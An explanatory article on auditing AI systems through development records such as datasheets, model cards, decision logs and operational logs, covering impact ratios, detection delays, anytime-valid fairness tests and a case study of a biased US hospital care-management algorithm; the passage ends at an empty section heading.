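# Auditing AI systems through records of how they were built

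## What an AI audit is and which records it uses

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of how people developed and used it, against a stated standard. The standard may be a law, a technical norm, or a company's own policy or public claims. Auditors get evidence from both tests of the system and records, which are the documents and logs that its builders and users kept while they worked. Good records may help someone notice discrimination or another unforeseen harm early, but records may also go unread or omit an important decision.

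Suppose a bank turns down a woman's loan application because its model gave her a score just below the cut-off. To find out why, an investigator would need to know which version of the model scored her, what the bank had entered about her, whose repayment histories the model had learned from, what it predicted, who set the cut-off, and whether anyone had compared refusals of women and men before launch. The score shows none of this, and the bank may not know either. The bank is only the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, and the vendor, the company that supplied the system, may hold most of the answers. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) cites an Australian case in which an applicant asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies and did not get the information, because the system belonged to a third party and counted as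 protected intellectual property.

### What counts as an audit

Definitions of an audit differ mainly in scope. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, defines a software audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to the rules, plans and procedures that apply to them. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) start from that definition in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) have the auditor examine an organisation's activities, records and claims as well as its technology. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of the book *Auditing AI*, uses the word more narrowly, for a way to understand a system "without direct access to the internals" (quoted in Scheffler, 2026, *Opening AI's black box*). An auditor in this narrower sense tests a system from outside and measures its outputs, making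 little use of internal records, so an audit based on records needs the broader definition.

A benchmark test falls short of an audit. It scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, but someone still has to decide what score counts as a pass. A lender could also break equal-treatment law even if its model predicts defaults correctly nine times in ten.

Routine monitoring tracks a system over time, as when a bank plots its approval rate every day to see when it changes. An auditor instead reaches a conclusion about a system as it stood on a certain date. Brundage and colleagues warn that such a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, check it again after a major release or a serious incident, and leave the fast-changing parts to automated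 monitoring.

An explanation of a single decision reveals even less. The refused applicant might learn that her debts were too high for her income. That could be accurate even if the fault lay in the bank's purpose for using the model or in an assumption somebody made while designing it. Cobbe and colleagues borrow their alternative from English administrative law, which imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons. Judges mostly ask whether the process was sound, meaning that the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can assess an automated decision in the same way by examining the factors the designers selected, the training data and the data entered for the case, without understanding the model's inner workings.

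*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, explainability and auditability, which writers on AI often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability is whether people can follow how the system reaches its outputs. Auditability is whether an independent assessor can systematically check the system and the processes around it against a set standard. A bank could publish a scoring formula that any customer can follow but keep no record of who approved the cut-off or which customers it refused, which would make its system explainable but barely auditable. A neural network that nobody can explain may be quite auditable if its developers kept good records and let an auditor read them.

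AI auditing has precedents in accounting and banking. Raji and colleagues recount that corporate auditors in the 1950s worked by hand "around the computer" and began to audit the accounting systems themselves only after the scandals of the 1970s. Banks have long had to validate their lending and trading models, and in 2011 US regulators issued guidance that validators should have some independence from the people who built the model.

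### Internal and external auditors

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits of the AI systems it builds or uses. People outside the organisation carry out external audits, whether or not it invited or paid them.

The argument for internal audit is that employees have more access than outsiders and can act earlier. Raji and her co-authors, most of them then at Google, pointed out that outsiders could usually see only a model's outputs, while employees could examine its training data and intermediate versions, which companies guard as trade secrets. Outsiders also tended to examine a system only after launch, when it had already hurt someone. An internal team that follows a staged procedure alongside the developers can recommend changing or dropping the product before anyone outside the company has used it.

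Internal auditors risk losing their independence, and with it their credibility. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. According to Verma and colleagues, outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. When a product team checks its own product, he prefers to call this "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

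A journalist who tests a publicly available AI service without the company's permission can choose the question and publish the answer, but sees little and may face legal threats. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for research done in good faith. Auditors invited by the company see more, but developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. An auditor paid by the company may also lose the next contract after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms of engagement and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and auditing.

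Internal and external audits can support each other. Documents that an internal team produces before launch may later show an external auditor choices that no test of the finished system could reveal.

### The records, one by one

Development records are written evidence of the choices made in building a system, covering its goal, data, tests, changes and approvals. Operational logs automatically record what a system in use received, produced and did, and which version was running. The table lists five development records and the operational log, with the question each would help answer for the refused borrower.

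| Record | Who writes it | When | Question about the refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The people who collect and prepare the data | Before, during and after collection, with updates for new versions | Whose repayment histories did the model learn from, and who was missing? |
| Model card | The developers who release the model | At release | What did they intend the model for, and how well does it work for women of her age? |
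| Decision log | Managers and developers | At each choice, from the first proposal onwards | Who chose the cut-off and the quantity to predict, and why? |
| Version history | Developers, largely through their software tools | At every change | Which model scored her, and how did it differ from the one before? |
| Test report | Developers or a separate test team | Before launch and after major changes | Did anyone compare errors between groups, and what did they find? |
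| Operational log | The running system, automatically | At every decision | What went in, what came out, and did an employee step in? |

A datasheet documents the data that developers use to train or test a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the practice, borrowing it from electronics, where even a simple capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The dataset's creators answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. For example, they report whether the sample is representative of the larger set and how they checked, who collected the data, and how much those people were paid. The questions are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, and creators should read them all before collecting any data, while they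 can still change their plans.

Auditors sometimes forget that Gebru and colleagues did not design datasheets to track versions or to prove what a dataset contains. An auditor who doubts a datasheet has to examine the data itself.

**Model cards.** *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) responded to a series of failures discovered only after systems were released. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. The paper proposes that each released model come with a one- or two-page document listing its version and type, its intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, the measures and data they used to test it, ethical considerations and caveats. The main part of the document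 is a set of results for separate groups and for combinations of groups.

Mitchell and colleagues use a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why model cards should report results for combinations of groups, such as Black women. The court reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. A card that reported results only for women and for Black people would repeat the court's mistake, since it could hide poor results for Black women. The format is less strict about training data. It accepts minimal information if the developer cannot provide more, so a model card cannot replace a datasheet.

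**Decision logs** have no standard form, and in practice the evidence is scattered across minutes, contracts, tickets and emails. Above all, an auditor wants to know why the developers chose their target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict, which may differ from what its users care about. For example, a school that wants to identify successful students might train a model to predict grade averages because it already has them. Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording which stand-ins like this a team chose and why, along with the system's original aim and justification, the terms on which the organisation bought it, managers' approvals and the options the team rejected. Much of this goes unrecorded because nobody thinks it is relevant, which they call "unwitting opacity". Makers of medical devices are less likely to leave such gaps because US federal law requires them to document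 their design process, and they keep evidence of reviews, tests and changes in a design history file.

**Version histories.** A model used to turn someone down in March may no longer exist in June. *AI System Documentation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites one commenter's advice that deployers record what they deployed, what changed between development and deployment, and what went wrong. Another firm proposed that the records for any model cover at least what someone would need to train it again, including the settings and the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

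**Test reports** record results and the choice of what to measure, which can determine the conclusion. Cobbe and colleagues recall the dispute over an American model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model had rated Black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that, at any given score, roughly equal shares of Black and white defendants did reoffend. Both statements were true, and when recorded reoffending differs between groups, no imperfect model can satisfy both measures of fairness. A test report that gave only one of these measures, and didn't record who chose it, would have left readers unaware of the other side of the dispute.

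In **operational logs**, software records the time, inputs, output, version and any unusual event for each decision. Where people take part, somebody has to record what they did too. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice drifts away from the manual. For example, a bank's procedures may require an employee to review every refusal near the cut-off, but only a log can show if those reviews lasted just four seconds.

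These records are of limited use unless they are linked. An audit trail links dated development records and operational logs so that an investigator can trace a result back to the choices behind it. In the borrower's case, the log entry would lead to a model version, and the version would lead to a training run and a test report. The training run would lead to a dataset and its datasheet, and the cut-off would lead to the manager who approved it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* describes entries that record who changed what, when and why, in a form that reveals tampering. The institute acknowledges that large projects can generate terabytes of material, that logging can slow developers down, and that reading the records takes time and expertise.

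More logging is not always better. Records about people create privacy risks, and an auditor who receives every record may miss the relevant ones. NTIA favoured keeping records for the whole life of the system plus a number of years. Commenters' suggestions included three years and at least seven years.

### Datasheets and model cards today

Researchers have cited the original paper for each proposal more than 2,000 times, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). Of the two, model cards came into wider practical use. Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, built them into its model pages after Margaret Mitchell moved there.

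In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on the site, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. All but two had a model card, and about three-quarters of the 500 had fields dealing specifically with safety. Many of the safety passages were stock warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", without the tests that led to the warning or the conditions in which the model fails. Developers also rarely disclosed in any standard way which other models had supplied training examples or feedback. The depth of these disclosures depended on who developed the model and hardly at all on how popular it was.

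Smaller samples show the same pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that more than 90 described the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing needs, while only about 60 named uses to avoid. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that popular cards are typically short, with a median of 451 words for the most downloaded models and 483 for the most liked. Of 18 popular cards examined closely in that study, 12 had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. An auditor can therefore expect a model to have a card, but not one that answers many of the audit's questions.

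Large AI companies have become less forthcoming about their main models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what they publish about these models out of 100, and the average fell from 58 to about 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. New criteria, which Stanford HAI mentions in *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, may explain part of the drop, but Meta's fall from 60 to 31 seems too large to attribute to scoring changes alone.

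Datasheets are still mostly a recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an organisation admit a training dataset to its registry only if it has a datasheet. The datasheet would record practical details, such as how the team filled in missing values, so that the next user does not have to reconstruct them.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to draft model cards. This may well fill fields that would otherwise stay empty, since an interview study cited in the paper found that developers left to themselves are selective about which ethical issues they document. But Gebru and colleagues had ruled out automation for datasheets because they wanted dataset creators to stop and think, and a language model can complete a record without anyone doing that.

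### Levels of access

Records help only those who may read them, and auditors' permissions vary a good deal.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. For example, the auditor could submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values the model computes on the way to an output). Diakopoulos gives the example of an auditor who uses a chatbot's weights to train it further and see whether that undoes its safeguards.

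Access to documents and staff is a separate permission, and an auditor may have it without either of the others. It covers training data, development records, meeting minutes and interviews. Paired applications might show that the bank's model scores women lower, but only the records or the people involved could reveal that a manager had seen the same result before launch and approved the model anyway. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets, such as letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If a deployer relies on a vendor's model, the auditor may need permission from both. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is ever enough for a serious audit.

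### Selection rate and impact ratio

Many audits for discrimination consist mainly of calculating each group's impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom a system selects, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate.

Say an employer's model screens 200 men and 150 women, and passes 60 of the men and 27 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 60/200, or 30%, and 27/150, or 18%. The impact ratio for women is 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the model would have had to pass 36 women.

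The figure of 0.8 comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), those agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio is a rough warning sign. With only ten women in the pool, one extra interview would shift their selection rate by ten percentage points. The ratio also doesn't identify the cause, which might be the training data, the target variable or a real difference in qualifications. An auditor has to consult the development records to tell these apart.

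The guidelines may not last. The law firm NT Lakis reports in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* that the Justice Department concluded in a June 2026 opinion that their framework was inconsistent with Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, according to the same report. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York City has its own rule, set out in the city consumer and worker protection department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), which requires a bias audit of an automated hiring tool to calculate selection rates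 by race or ethnicity and by sex.

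## How records shorten the time before a harm is found

Time to detection is the time from the first harm to the first finding that identifies it. Raji and colleagues suggest that explicitly documenting a system's purpose, data and model could help its makers identify hazards earlier, but they did not test this. Whether a record helps depends on what is delaying detection.

A harm continues until someone notices a signal, confirms that it is real, traces its cause, and gets somebody to act. Time to detection covers only the first two of these steps.

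People who suffer discrimination are badly placed to notice it, because a rejected job applicant, for example, knows only about her own rejection. Overall accuracy figures can also hide the problem. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan note in *KAISEN* (2026) that a US hospital algorithm scored Black patients too low, but its aggregate results did not show this. If the organisation records results separately for each group, someone whose job is to look for gaps can find them. A datasheet may help even before launch by showing which groups are scarce in the training data, since a model is likely to fail on those groups, according to *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022).

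To confirm the signal, an investigator needs enough cases to rule out chance. Records can save months by letting the investigator use old cases instead of waiting for new ones.

Investigators can easily misidentify the cause of a disparity. Roy and colleagues created synthetic patients so that they knew the cause of every disparity, then tested whether a diagnostic program could identify it. The program classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. It looks for the cause in a list of proxy columns, data fields that can stand in for membership of a group. When the researchers gave it the wrong list, it did not identify the model as the cause in any of 48 cases where it was, and it gave no warning of the failure. Notes on what each field means and where it came from would help an investigator choose the right columns.

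Once a harm is found, somebody with authority has to change or stop the system. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to respond to an audit by asking how close to equal the results have to be. If managers wrote down a limit before launch and named the person who must respond when the system exceeds it, nobody has to start that argument after the harm is found.

### How long a test takes

Suppose an employer's screening tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women for interview, which is an impact ratio of 0.75. A gap like this can easily arise by chance among a few dozen applicants. Before testing for it, a statistician chooses a significance level, here 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm if the tool is fair. She also chooses the power, here 80%, which is the chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The number of people she needs in each group is approximately

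n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve for the 5% significance level and 80% power. If 50 women and at least 50 men apply each week, the employer has enough data after 18 weeks. If only five women apply each week, it needs about three and a half years. The table shows how the wait changes with the circumstances.

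| Situation | Women needed | Wait at 50 a week | Wait at 5 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many men as women | 900 | 18 weeks | 3½ years |
| Ten times as many men as women | 450 | 9 weeks | 21 months |
| Equal numbers, but the tool selects 17.5% of women | 3,800 | 1½ years | 15 years |
| Equal numbers, but one in five records gives the wrong sex | 2,500 | 50 weeks | 10 years |

These waits apply to an employer that starts collecting data when the fault begins. If it has logged every decision along with the applicant's sex, an auditor who arrives in week 30 can run the test the same day. No direct test is possible if the employer never recorded sex, even with a large number of applicants. The auditor could guess sex from first names, but wrong guesses mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. If one guess in five is wrong, a gap of five percentage points would look like three. The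 employer could also start asking applicants their sex now, but it would take another 18 weeks to collect enough data.

By the time 900 women have applied, about 45 have missed an interview they would have had if women had been selected at the men's rate. That number is the same whether the applications took 18 weeks or three and a half years to arrive. With evidence from live use, the harm always has to happen before anyone can count it. An employer with 1,800 suitable old applications on file could have found the gap before launch by running them through the tool.

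The timing of audits adds more delay. If an auditor comes once a year and a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, the average wait for the next visit is six months. In the example, an auditor who needs 18 weeks of data would find the fault after 44 weeks on average, while an employer testing at the right moment would find it after 18. A visit that comes too early may miss the gap. After ten weeks, with 500 women on record, the chance of detecting it is only about 55%.

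### Checking often without false alarms

Checking a system more often can reveal harms sooner. *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes proposals for continuous auditing, in which software compares a system with the relevant standards in nearly real time. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that plots fairness measures as line charts so that users can see when one crosses a limit.

But an employer that runs an ordinary test every week, and stops at the first alarm, gives a fair tool a new chance to fail every week. The statistician Klim McPherson calculated that in clinical trials, testing the data ten times as they accumulate raises a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*. He could bring the rate back to 5% by using a threshold of 1.07% for each test, but only if the researchers fixed the number of tests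 in advance. An employer that monitors a tool for as long as it uses it cannot fix that number. Anyone who keeps repeating an ordinary test indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, however often anyone looks and whenever they decide to stop. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, constructed one around an imaginary gambler who bets that a system is unfair. In the hiring example she starts with one dollar, and in each round she looks at the results of one man and one woman. Her money changes according to the rule

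new money = old money × (1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result))

where a result is 1 for selection and 0 for rejection, and λ is the share of her money that she stakes before seeing the results. Say she stakes 17% on men doing better. If the tool selects only the man, her money grows by 17%. If it selects only the woman, she loses 17%, and if both get the same result nothing changes.

When the tool is fair, the two unequal results are equally likely, so on average she gains nothing. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that she ever reaches 20 dollars to one in 20. The auditor can therefore check her money after every round and conclude that the tool is unfair as soon as it reaches 20 dollars. With selection rates of 20% and 15%, the tool selects only the man in 17% of rounds and only the woman in 12%, so her money tends to grow. It would reach 20 dollars after about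 700 rounds on average, or 14 weeks at 50 women a week. This estimate is a little optimistic because her 17% stake happens to be the best one for this gap. In a real test, she would have to learn from earlier rounds how much to stake and on which group, which takes longer.

Small gaps still take a long time to detect. Chugg and colleagues proved that the expected wait grows roughly with one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the wait about four times as long. They also tried the betting method on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance, and compared it with ordinary tests repeated on successive batches. Without a correction, the ordinary tests were occasionally faster but had a very high false-alarm rate. With a correction, they were slower than betting. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method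 stayed within its guaranteed limit on false alarms, while even the corrected tests sometimes raised more than they should have.

Simpler monitors may need adjusting for each place that uses them. Roy and colleagues tested one that adds up deviations from normal and sounds an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A threshold tuned on one group of synthetic patients did not transfer to another group.

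Zhou and colleagues extended anytime-valid testing to audits in which the auditor chooses each case based on the last one, as people often do when they probe a chatbot for weaknesses. They sometimes reached a sound conclusion from as few as 20 observations. The auditor looks for any sizeable group of cases in which the system performs below a set level, and needs far fewer samples with a strong suspicion about where to look. However, if a weak auditor finds nothing, the system may still have a serious fault.

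### Searching through old versions

Once the employer has confirmed the gap, saved versions of the tool can help show which version introduced it. Suppose there are 64 versions and the latest has the gap. An investigator runs a stored set of applications through version 32. If the gap appears, one of versions 1 to 32 introduced it. If not, one of versions 33 to 64 did. Each test halves the number of versions left to consider, so six tests are enough. Checking the versions in order could take 63. Programmers call this method bisection and use it to find bugs.

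The search is reliable only if one version introduced the fault and every later version kept it. If developers removed the fault in version 20 and brought it back in version 45, the search may end in the wrong place. Every version must also still run, which requires the old settings and supporting software as well as the model file. Finally, the fault must lie in the tool. If the applicants changed and the tool did not, every version would show the same gap on recent applications, and the search would end at version 1.

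The comparisons must also be reliable. If each had an independent 80% chance of detecting the fault, six comparisons would all succeed only about one time in four. Running the same large set of applications through every version reduces this problem, because differences in the results then come from the versions rather than the applicants.

Finding the version that introduced a harm doesn't explain the cause, because the developers may have changed the training data, the settings and the cut-off all at once. Raji and colleagues note that machine learning makes such changes harder to separate, because a model mixes its sources of data and altering one can change the effect of the others. An investigator with a decision log could at least see what the developers changed and what they were trying to achieve.

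### The procedure of Raji and colleagues

Companies seldom keep all of these records without planning to. Raji and colleagues designed an internal audit procedure that produces documents at each of its five stages. They illustrated it with two invented clients of a consulting firm, one that wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth and another that wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse.

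**Scoping** establishes what the system is for and whom it could hurt. The product team supplies its requirements and the principles it has promised to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the proposed use, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups. They also write a social impact assessment.

During **mapping**, the auditors identify who is building each part of the system and what already exists. They produce a stakeholder map, a diagram of the development process and transcripts of interviews with the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique for listing the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the child abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

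In **artifact collection**, auditors gather the documents that the developers should have produced, including model cards and datasheets, and record on a checklist which ones they have and which are missing. They may require the team to write a missing document, or write it themselves. In the photo booth example, a datasheet reveals a likely problem before anyone runs a test. The training photographs include fairly similar numbers of women and men, but about 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger.

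During **testing**, the auditors try to make the system fail, using the list of possible failures as a guide. They record the results and draw up a risk chart that ranks each failure by likelihood and severity.

During **Reflection**, auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage. They agree with the engineers on a plan for fixing the problems, collect everything in a design history file, and write a summary report. The photo booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces, while the child abuse project might stop altogether.

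Others have since used the procedure. A student thesis, *Auditing Algorithms* (2020), applied it to RobBERT, a Dutch language model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) drew on it to develop an interview protocol, a scale of organisational maturity and a reporting format, and applied these to real systems. Liu and colleagues adapted it for medicine, where a hospital that can't alter a vendor's model may still limit its use or withdraw it.

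The hip-fracture audit by Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, has the most detailed results. Their model read x-rays from a hospital in Adelaide and outperformed five radiologists on a set of 400. A radiologist examined the model's ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones appeared repeatedly. The team then searched the set and found six x-rays with conditions such as Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The model had misread half of those, compared with 2.5% of the whole set, and the team discovered this before any patient had depended on the model.

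This is good evidence that a structured audit can find a fault before launch, but weaker evidence that documents speed up detection. Nobody audited the same model without them, and a specialist found the fault by looking at mistakes. She needed the stored images from the records, with a reliable diagnosis for each. Six cases are also very few. Liu and colleagues advise auditors to treat such a finding as a lead and to confirm it in a larger sample.

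### Logs that reveal tampering

A hash-chained log lets investigators detect whether someone has rewritten old records. A hash function calculates a short code from a text of any length. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible.

Each log entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose entry 40 reads "women's selection rate 15%" and a manager later changes it to 19%. The fingerprint of entry 40 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 41. If the manager updates that copy, the fingerprint of entry 41 changes too and no longer matches the copy in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later entry, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. A rewritten log would then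 not match the outsider's copy.

With that precaution, the chain proves that nobody has altered an entry since the outsider received the fingerprint. It can also show that the company had a damaging test result by a certain date, but it does not prove that the result was correct. If an engineer wrote that she had compared men and women when she hadn't, the chain preserves her false statement. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

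### Five conditions

Records help people find a harm sooner only if someone recorded the relevant fact accurately, someone able to judge the record can see it, an auditor can link it to outcomes for each group, and someone acts on the finding. There are serious objections to relying on any of these conditions.

An unforeseen harm is one that the people writing the records did not consider. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, warn that checking a system against its developers' own definition of quality cannot uncover blind spots in its design. This is a strong objection to relying on forms and reports alone, but a weaker one to keeping raw material, which people can use later to answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could look for Paget's disease because they still had the x-rays, but they had no access to patients'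 race or ethnicity and so could not compare patients by either.

Accuracy is hard to guarantee when the people who write the records have an interest in looking careful. Benbouzid and colleagues observe that auditors who work from documents have to trust that the documents are correct. A false record may be worse than none, since an auditor who reads that the team has already tested for discrimination may not test again. Even an honest report can mislead, because, as Roy and colleagues point out, a finding of no disparity may mean that there is none, that the auditor tested the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and the printed output looks the same in all three cases. The best protection is to let auditors run some tests of their own.

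The independent experts best placed to judge a record often cannot see it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out that the audit procedure of Raji and colleagues assumes developers cooperate. The 2026 audit was done from outside the social media company with only part of its code, and it listed dead ends where an internal auditor could have asked an engineer. Publishing records does not fully solve the problem. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards, which makes it slow to find the same fact about two systems.

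Linking records to outcomes for each group requires sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which applicants may reasonably refuse to give to a company they suspect of discrimination. The outcome is often missing too. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and Liu and colleagues note that hospitals do not routinely establish the true diagnosis for every case a model reads. Comparing error rates also takes far more people than comparing selection rates. An auditor checking whether a model misses more sick patients in one group can count only the sick ones. If one patient in ten has the disease, a test that needs 900 sick people per group needs 9,000 patients per group. Where the data exist, they may be stored in separate systems, and *AuditMAI* (2024) argues that auditors must first combine them into a common view of the whole system.

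Finally, the delay may have causes other than ignorance. Managers who profit from a system can leave a well-documented fault alone, and a company that fears lawsuits may prefer its staff to write less down. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) reports interviews about internal oversight of AI. One participant's view came down to "If your boss cares, you care," and some others expected oversight jobs to be vulnerable in an economic downturn. A dated record can't make managers care, but if a court or regulator has the power to demand it, the record can show what the managers knew and when.

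## Two US hospital algorithms checked by outside researchers

American hospitals relied for years on two commercial algorithms before outside researchers reported serious faults in them. One algorithm selected patients for extra care, and the other warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers found both faults using records the hospitals already held.

### A care programme that selected patients by cost

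Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to predict who will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year.

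The researchers studied a tool from Optum, part of the UnitedHealth Group. It used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital in the study automatically qualified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

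The target variable was therefore cost, although the programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs. Sicker people cost more on average, but cost is a misleading measure of need if two groups receive different amounts of care for the same illness. Suppose that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of treatment a year for a white patient and $1,500 for a Black patient, who finds it harder to get to a clinic. Ten patients, five from each group, compete for four places.

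| Chronic illnesses | Cost of the white patient | Cost of the Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |

A model that predicts these costs perfectly gives places to the white patients with six, five and four illnesses and to the Black patient with six. The Black patient with five illnesses ranks below the white patient with four because her care costs $500 less. If the model had ranked people by number of illnesses, two patients from each group would have received places. Removing race from the data doesn't help, because the Black patients' earlier bills were lower too.

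Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year on average than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty, transport, work and childcare may still keep people from getting treatment, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices may also play a part.

### What the researchers could see

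The team worked with a large academic hospital and had no contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They had each patient's score, the data behind it and the quantity the model predicted. They could also link the scores to later diagnoses, laboratory results, blood pressure readings and bills. An auditor with only black-box access would not have learned how ill the real patients with each score were.

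At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. But their costs were similar. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A fairness audit comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

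The researchers used a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the two patients nearest the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients whom the system selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

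That figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which no model knows in advance, so it doesn't measure the effect of giving the model a better target. In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The model trained on illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

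Doctors made the final decision on many patients, but they corrected only a small part of the disparity. Of the people who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked the same number of people at random from each score band, the share would have been 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes adding this improvement to the product only as a goal for a future round of development.

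Within days of publication, New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to stop using the program, Impact Pro, unless it could show that the program did not discriminate, as reported in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The company defended its product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

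### Whether a written justification would have helped

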